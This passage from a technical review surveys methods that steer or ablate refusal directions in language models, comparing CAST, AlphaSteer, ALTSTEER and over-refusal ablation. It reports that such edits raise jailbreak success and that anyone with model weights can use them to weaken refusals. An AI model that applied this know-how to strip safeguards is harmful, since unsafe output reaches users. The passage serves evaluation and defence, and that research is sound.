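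Llama's results follow the same pattern as Phi's but are better, because the gap between unsafe and safe refusals widened by 11 points. At a clamp of 1.5, the model refused 72.8% of unsafe prompts and 6.9% of safe ones, while MMLU fell only 2.4 points and GSM8K rose. Capability collapsed quickly at higher clamps, with GSM8K down to 7.1% at a clamp of 3. Both checks used an SAE at layer 6, so they can't rule out that an early layer is a bad place to intervene.

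If some features steer with fewer side effects than others, a developer would want to identify them before running many tests. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict side effects from statistics that take little compute, such as how closely a feature's direction aligns with those of other features and how strongly the feature directly affects the output. The idea is that a push along a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ disturbs a later feature in proportion to that feature's sensitivity along $\mathbf{d}_i$, so a direction closely aligned with many others should disturb more features.

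Duan measured 300 features in each of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the number of later features that moved. Features predicted to be clean caused about a quarter less disturbance, relative to their effect on the output, than features predicted to be messy, but their effects were not significantly more consistent across texts. In Pythia 70M, the screening improved consistency but did not reduce disturbance. It did both in GPT-2 small and helped only slightly in Gemma 2 2B. The best predictor also differed between models. Duan tested small pushes on Wikipedia text and did not measure refusal or benchmark scores, so we don't know whether this screening would have favoured feature 20528 over 22373.

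### Steering only when needed

The main response to all these drawbacks is that refusal doesn't need strengthening on inputs such as maths problems. Conditional steering applies the edit only when a test on the input or its activations indicates that it is needed.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this with a separate classifier, WildGuard. If it labelled a prompt safe, Phi-3 Mini ran normally; otherwise they clamped feature 22373 to 12. Phi-3 Mini refused 85.9% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and only 9.1% of safe ones, a gap of 77 points, and MMLU stayed at 66.2%. This is much better than constant steering. But nearly all the separation between safe and unsafe prompts came from the classifier, and the test prompts came from the same project that produced it. A jailbreak that the classifier labels safe also avoids the steering. A more basic objection is that once a classifier has flagged a prompt,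 the developer could return a fixed refusal and skip the SAE. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering on borderline prompts, where the classifier's confidence is low, which seems a better use of steering.

Conditional Activation Steering, or CAST, takes its test from the model's own activations. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, compute a condition vector $\mathbf{c}$, the direction that best separates the activations of harmful prompts from those of harmless ones. While the model reads a prompt, CAST measures how well the activation $\mathbf{h}$ lines up with $\mathbf{c}$ and compares the result with a threshold $\theta$:

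$$
\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + f\,\alpha\,\mathbf{v}
$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}$ induces refusal, and $f$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A grid search selects the layer, the threshold and whether the similarity must be above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the search selected layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048. The model's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and legal questions, or reverse one so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions.

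The harmless prompts in that test were ordinary instructions of the kind Lee and colleagues had used to set the threshold. CAST can fail badly on other kinds of text. Sheng and colleagues ran it on three newer models, and all three scored 0% on two maths benchmarks. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, found a similar drop in Llama 3.1 8B, from 74.6% to 0.4% on GSM8K, and traced it to many maths questions falling on the harmful side of the threshold. Both teams were promoting rival methods, and a condition vector built with maths among the harmless examples might well avoid the problem, but the threshold could still fail on other kinds of prompt that weren't used to set it.

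AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' own method, has no threshold. It multiplies the activation by a matrix that they design to give roughly zero for harmless prompts and the refusal vector for harmful ones:

$$
\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lambda\,\tilde{\Delta}\,P\,\mathbf{h}
$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the null space of the harmless activations, the directions in which a large sample of them has no component. A regression then fits $\tilde{\Delta}$ to map what remains of a harmful activation to the refusal vector $\mathbf{r}$. Suppose that activations have two dimensions and the harmless ones all lie along (1, 0). Then $P$ keeps only the second coordinate. A harmful activation at (2, 1) becomes (0, 1), which $\tilde{\Delta}$ maps to $\mathbf{r}$. A harmless one at (3, 0) becomes (0, 0), so the edit adds nothing. A new harmless prompt with an activation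 at (3, 0.1) would receive a tenth of $\mathbf{r}$, whereas a threshold might have applied the whole vector.

Real activations have few directions that harmless prompts never use, so Sheng and colleagues' method, AlphaSteer, treats the least-used directions as unused. Its guarantee of leaving harmless prompts unaffected is therefore only approximate, but it worked well in their tests of seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B resisted an average of 91.9% of the attacks, up from 48.0%, while it answered 91.2% of XSTest's safe prompts (92.4% before) and scored 84% on GSM8K (81% before). Gemma 2 9B's resistance rose from 24.7% to 98.2%, and its XSTest compliance fell from 82.0% to 79.2%. They did not test larger models or reasoning models. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports better trade-offs than AlphaSteer on three models by setting the steering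 strength separately for each token. It also found that AlphaSteer lost the most performance on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had seen little loss.

ALTSTEER, published in 2026, tries to improve the text of steered refusals, most of which are a single stock sentence. Kwon and colleagues build a second vector from the difference between refusals that include an explanation and a safe alternative and refusals that include neither. They then subtract its overlap with the refusal direction, as Wang and colleagues did with their vector. Steering starts when the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the refusal direction, averaged over all layers, is positive. As the reply proceeds, the strength of the refusal vector falls and that of the second vector rises. In Llama 3.1 8B, they start at 1.5 and 1.0, reach 0.75 and 1.5 by the 128th token, and would end at 0 and 2.0 after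 512 tokens.

Across four sets of harmful requests, ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama's replies that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. GSM8K and XSTest scores hardly changed, so its gate avoided CAST's trouble with maths. But 18.0% of the alternatives contained unsafe material, up from 8.6%, and unsafe alternatives rose from about 2% to about 13% of all replies, a serious drawback for a safety method. Qwen 2.5 7B already offered alternatives in 89.8% of its replies and gained nothing overall. Refusal rates barely moved in either model, so ALTSTEER changes how a model refuses more than how often. Its gate also depends on the model already leaning towards refusal. The gate missed 23.5% of harmful prompts in Llama, and a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal direction would probably get past it too.

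## How precise are these edits under harder tests, and could they serve in deployed models?

Wang and colleagues checked that their edited models still refused harmful requests, but those requests were plainly worded. People often disguise harmful requests to deployed models. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, surveyed 12 earlier papers on steering and found that none tested whether disguised requests break the behaviour an edit is meant to preserve. They then ran this test on several methods, including Wang and colleagues'.

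### Three kinds of specificity

Specificity is the degree to which an edit changes only the behaviour it was meant to change. Goyal and Daumé measure it as the change in some score $m$ between the original model $\mathcal{M}$ and the steered model $\mathcal{M}'$:

$$
\Delta = m(\mathcal{M}') - m(\mathcal{M})
$$

A large negative value means that the edit did damage. They distinguish three kinds of specificity by what the score measures:

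- **General specificity** covers unrelated abilities. They used MMLU, GSM8K and the fluency of replies to ordinary instructions.
- **Control specificity** covers closely related behaviour that should stay the same. For an edit against over-refusal, this is the refusal of plainly harmful requests.
- **Robust specificity** covers the same related behaviour under harder conditions, here when a jailbreak accompanies the harmful request.

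Goyal and Daumé tested five methods of reducing over-refusal on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the methods add a vector to the activations. One computes the vector by difference-in-means, one takes it from a linear classifier, and two train it on example replies. The fifth is Wang and colleagues' ablation, which already includes protection for true refusals, so to make the comparison fair, Goyal and Daumé gave the other methods examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. To test robustness, they combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge the replies.

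The table gives the results for Wang and colleagues' method, before and after the edit.

| Model | PHTest answered | OR-Bench hard subset answered | Plain harmful requests: safe replies | Harmful requests with a jailbreak: safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 93% | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 91% | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 96% | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
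| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72% | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

The edit clearly succeeded in the first three columns of results. It reduced over-refusal in every model and hardly affected replies to plain harmful requests. The perfect score on OR-Bench may be inflated, because the compliance measure counts any reply without a stock refusal as an answer. The jailbreak results in the last column are much worse. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 45% of the jailbreaks before the edit and 70% after it.

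The other four methods followed the same pattern. General ability mostly held, and the one bad exception was a trained vector that cut Qwen's MMLU score from 62% to 33%. Safety on plain harmful requests also mostly held, though it fell by 7 to 10 points in four of the 20 combinations of method and model. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 19 to 30 points; the paper's text gives 35% to 55%, which are relative drops.

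Wang and colleagues' method was among the more balanced of the five. It lost the least robustness in Gemma, had the second-smallest loss or tied for it in Qwen and the smaller Llama, and ranked in the middle in Llama 3.1 8B. The method that lost the least in Qwen, 5 points, had also failed to reduce refusals on OR-Bench.

### Why the damage shows only under jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé propose that a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activation towards those of harmless requests. They plotted activations from a late layer of Qwen 2.5 7B in two dimensions, and the jailbroken requests lay close to the harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer prompts in that region would also make it more willing to answer jailbroken requests. The explanation fits the results, but it has not been tested causally, and the plot shows only two dimensions.

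It also suggests why orthogonalization doesn't prevent the damage. As a toy example, suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's components along the true-refusal vector $\mathbf{r}$ and the orthogonalized false-refusal vector $\mathbf{w}'$ add up to more than 3. Ablation sets the second component to zero.

- A plain harmful request at (4, 1) adds up to 5 before the edit and 4 after it, so the model still refuses.
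- A pseudo-harmful request at (1, 3) goes from 4 to 1, so the model now answers, as intended.
- A disguised harmful request at (1.5, 2) goes from 3.5 to 1.5, so the model now answers that too.

The edit leaves the component along $\mathbf{r}$ unchanged, but the disguise has already made that component small, and the refusal depended on the part that the edit removes.

Giving the four additive methods examples of correct refusals made no clear difference to robustness. Goyal and Daumé suggest tuning the vector on jailbreaks, but warn that this may not carry over to new attacks. The fragility seems to affect steering in general, since they also found it in an edit unrelated to refusal, which makes a model rely on a document in its prompt over what it learned in training. With Wang and colleagues' method, Llama 3.1 8B gave the document's answer 55% of the time when the two conflicted, up from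 35%, and answered about as well as before with no document. But when the document was irrelevant, its accuracy fell from 46% to 24%.

### Is one vector enough?

Wang and colleagues average all their pseudo-harmful prompts into one vector, which should work best if mistaken refusals all follow roughly the same direction. Maskey and colleagues found that the direction varies with the task in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that they may not. They studied refusals of harmless tasks applied to sensitive text, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". Their main set contained only 48 of these over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis, so they also built a set with twelve tasks and 233 over-refusals.

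In the larger set, the best single direction captured 47% of Llama's over-refusal directions across tasks, compared with 80% for refusals of harmful requests. The gap was much smaller in two other models, at 75% against 79% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% against 74% in Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma, the over-refusal and refusal directions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. So only the Llama results are good evidence that over-refusal varies strongly with the task.

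Maskey and colleagues also compared two remedies: global ablation, which removes the refusal direction on every prompt, and task-conditioned steering, which intervenes only within the part of activation space associated with the prompt's task. The unedited Llama wrongly refused 55% of the harmless tasks and rightly refused 65% of the harmful requests. Global ablation reduced these rates to 25% and 20%, and task-conditioned steering to 0% and 30%. Task-conditioned steering did better on both measures, but the model still lost more than half of its correct refusals.

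This comparison does not test Wang and colleagues' method. Maskey and colleagues ablated the plain refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$, whereas Wang and colleagues ablate $\mathbf{w}'$ in order to leave $\mathbf{r}$ unchanged. The prompts also differ, because most over-refusal benchmarks use direct questions rather than tasks to perform on a piece of text. Goyal and Daumé's results even suggest the opposite, since a single vector built from PHTest prompts worked very well on OR-Bench in the same Llama model.

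The task differences imply that an averaged vector will mainly capture what its source prompts have in common. A vector built from questions about how to kill a process or the lights may do little to stop a translation service from refusing to translate crime reports. A developer would need to build the vector from the kinds of prompt the product receives, and perhaps use several vectors.

A related question is how many directions it takes to control refusal at all. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, a different team from the one behind the ablation method, define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably control it. Adding the directions must produce the behaviour, ablating them must suppress it, and further directions must bring little improvement. Ablating $k$ directions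 works like ablating one:

$$
\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - P_k\,\mathbf{x}
$$

The matrix $P_k$ projects an activation onto the space spanned by the $k$ directions. The team tried up to five directions in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

One direction was enough to edit refusals that come from safety training. Different extraction methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well. This helps reconcile the single-direction view with Wollschläger and colleagues' cone, since many directions can be suitable even if an edit needs only one.

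Refusals that follow an instruction behaved differently. When a prompt told the models to refuse every request, ablating even five directions did not reliably stop the refusals, and in Qwen ablating three or more made the replies less coherent. The direction for safety refusals also had little effect on these instructed refusals. A system prompt's restrictions might therefore survive an edit aimed at safety refusals, which is mildly encouraging for developers. But ablating one direction did overcome an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and Wang, Miehling and colleagues did not test restrictions on topic. They did not test over-refusal either, so their result doesn't show how many directions are needed to fix it.

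Reasoning models complicate these edits further. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning one 8-billion-parameter model writes before its answer can weaken a single direction's control over refusal.

### Protecting refusal from other edits

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to refusal, and this can weaken refusal by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) took six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. Depending on the vector, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50.

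Vectors pointing partly against the refusal direction made attacks more successful, and vectors pointing partly along it made them less successful. Under one type of attack, cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in every model except the smallest, where it explained almost none.

The obvious precaution is to remove the vector's overlap with the refusal direction before using it. Wang and colleagues apply the same subtraction to their false-refusal vector, with $\lambda$ set to 1, but here it is meant to keep an edit for another behavior from weakening refusal. For example, if the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a vector for openness is (−0.5, 0.8), the corrected vector is (0, 0.8), which no longer pushes directly against refusal.

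The correction helped less than the strong correlation would suggest. On average, it shrank the vectors' effect on attack success by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For example, the average change in Qwen 2.5 14B under one attack fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. These averages count changes in either direction, so the correction also removes some of the benefit of vectors that happened to make a model safer.

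Li and colleagues suggest that some of the effect remains because refusal may involve more directions than the one they removed, and because later layers may recreate the removed component. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* had more success by searching for the direction that most harmed safety rather than assuming it was the refusal direction. Subtracting the refusal component takes almost no computation and seems worth doing, but developers shouldn't expect it to restore a model's original safety.

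### How editing compares with retraining

Chen and colleagues compared their training method, GOAL, with Wang and colleagues' ablation and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples. GOAL applies orthogonalization to gradients and trains the model to separate its activations for harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts. The comparison with fine-tuning shows how much of GOAL's advantage comes simply from training.

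| Model | Version | OR-Bench hard subset answered | OKTest answered | Safe replies on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Unmodified | 26.5% | 76.0% | 96% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 92.3% | 96% |
| | Single-vector ablation | 67.9% | 90.3% | 95% |
| | GOAL | 77.0% | 97.0% | 96% |
| Llama 2 13B | Unmodified | 20.0% | 72.0% | 96% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.0% | 94.0% | 97% |
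| | Single-vector ablation | 60.0% | 87.3% | 95% |
| | GOAL | 73.0% | 97.0% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | Unmodified | 62.3% | 64.0% | 90% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.1% | 74.7% | 96% |
| | Single-vector ablation | 67.5% | 78.0% | 87% |
| | GOAL | 70.1% | 87.3% | 97% |

GOAL did best throughout. It beat ablation by 7 to 10 points on OKTest, the fairer of the two tests because GOAL's training data included other prompts from OR-Bench. Chen and colleagues ran the ablation at its default settings, so tuning it to each model might have narrowed the gap.

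Still, these are good results for a method that involves no training. Ablation did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on OR-Bench in both Llama models and clearly better in Gemma. The score for Llama 2 7B is close to the 65.6% that Wang and colleagues reported, so a second team has roughly reproduced their main result.

For a model the size of Llama 2 7B, ablation saves only about ten minutes of computation, which is little reason to choose it. On a single data-centre GPU, GOAL took 11.72 minutes for this model, including about two minutes to find the gradient directions, and ordinary fine-tuning took 9.53 minutes. Ablation's more useful advantages are that it needs only sorted prompts, whereas GOAL needs a model reply for each training example, and that developers can adjust its strength by changing $\lambda$, without another training run.

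The evidence for both methods has two gaps. First, the JailbreakBench requests in this comparison were apparently plain, so GOAL might lose robustness to jailbreaks as the steering methods did. Second, compliance rates don't measure whether replies are helpful. When three people rated GOAL's replies to 200 pseudo-harmful prompts, they counted 10% as refusals but only 76% as both helpful and correct. They did not rate ablation's replies, and its compliance rates may overstate its usefulness in the same way.

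### What deployment would require

Every edit described here requires access to a model's activations or weights. A model's developer has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. A business that uses a closed model through its provider's interface does not, and Goyal and Daumé consider prompting the most practical alternative for such users. The evidence for these edits comes from research on open-weight models, most with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and doesn't show how the edits would perform in a large commercial system.

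An edited model should go through the same safety tests as a newly trained one. The developer should test it on jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests and a knowledge benchmark, because without jailbreaks, all of Goyal and Daumé's methods would have looked acceptable, or nearly so, in most models. The jailbreaks should include kinds not used to choose the vector or its strength. Maskey and colleagues add unfamiliar types of input and cases where the edit activates in the wrong context. If the product also steers for tone or personality, the developer should test the edits together, because Li and colleagues found that such vectors can also affect refusal.

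This testing probably requires more resources than the edit. Goyal and Daumé set aside 15 hours on a consumer graphics card to train and evaluate each combination of method and model, and their tests were modest by the standards of a commercial release. A developer would have to repeat the tests after each model update, since a vector extracted from one version may not suit the next.

These edits are most plausible for narrow uses. Maskey and colleagues recommend task-conditioned steering only for tasks that a developer has defined in advance and is confident are harmless. A translation or document-classification service fits that description, and over-refusal is a nuisance there. A general chatbot is a much harder case because it must handle disguised requests on any subject. Separate input and output filters might make up for some of the lost robustness, but a developer would have to test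 them together with the edited model to find out.

Publishing these methods is also risky, because anyone with a model's weights can use them to weaken its refusals. Goyal and Daumé therefore released their code but withheld the settings that could weaken deployed models.
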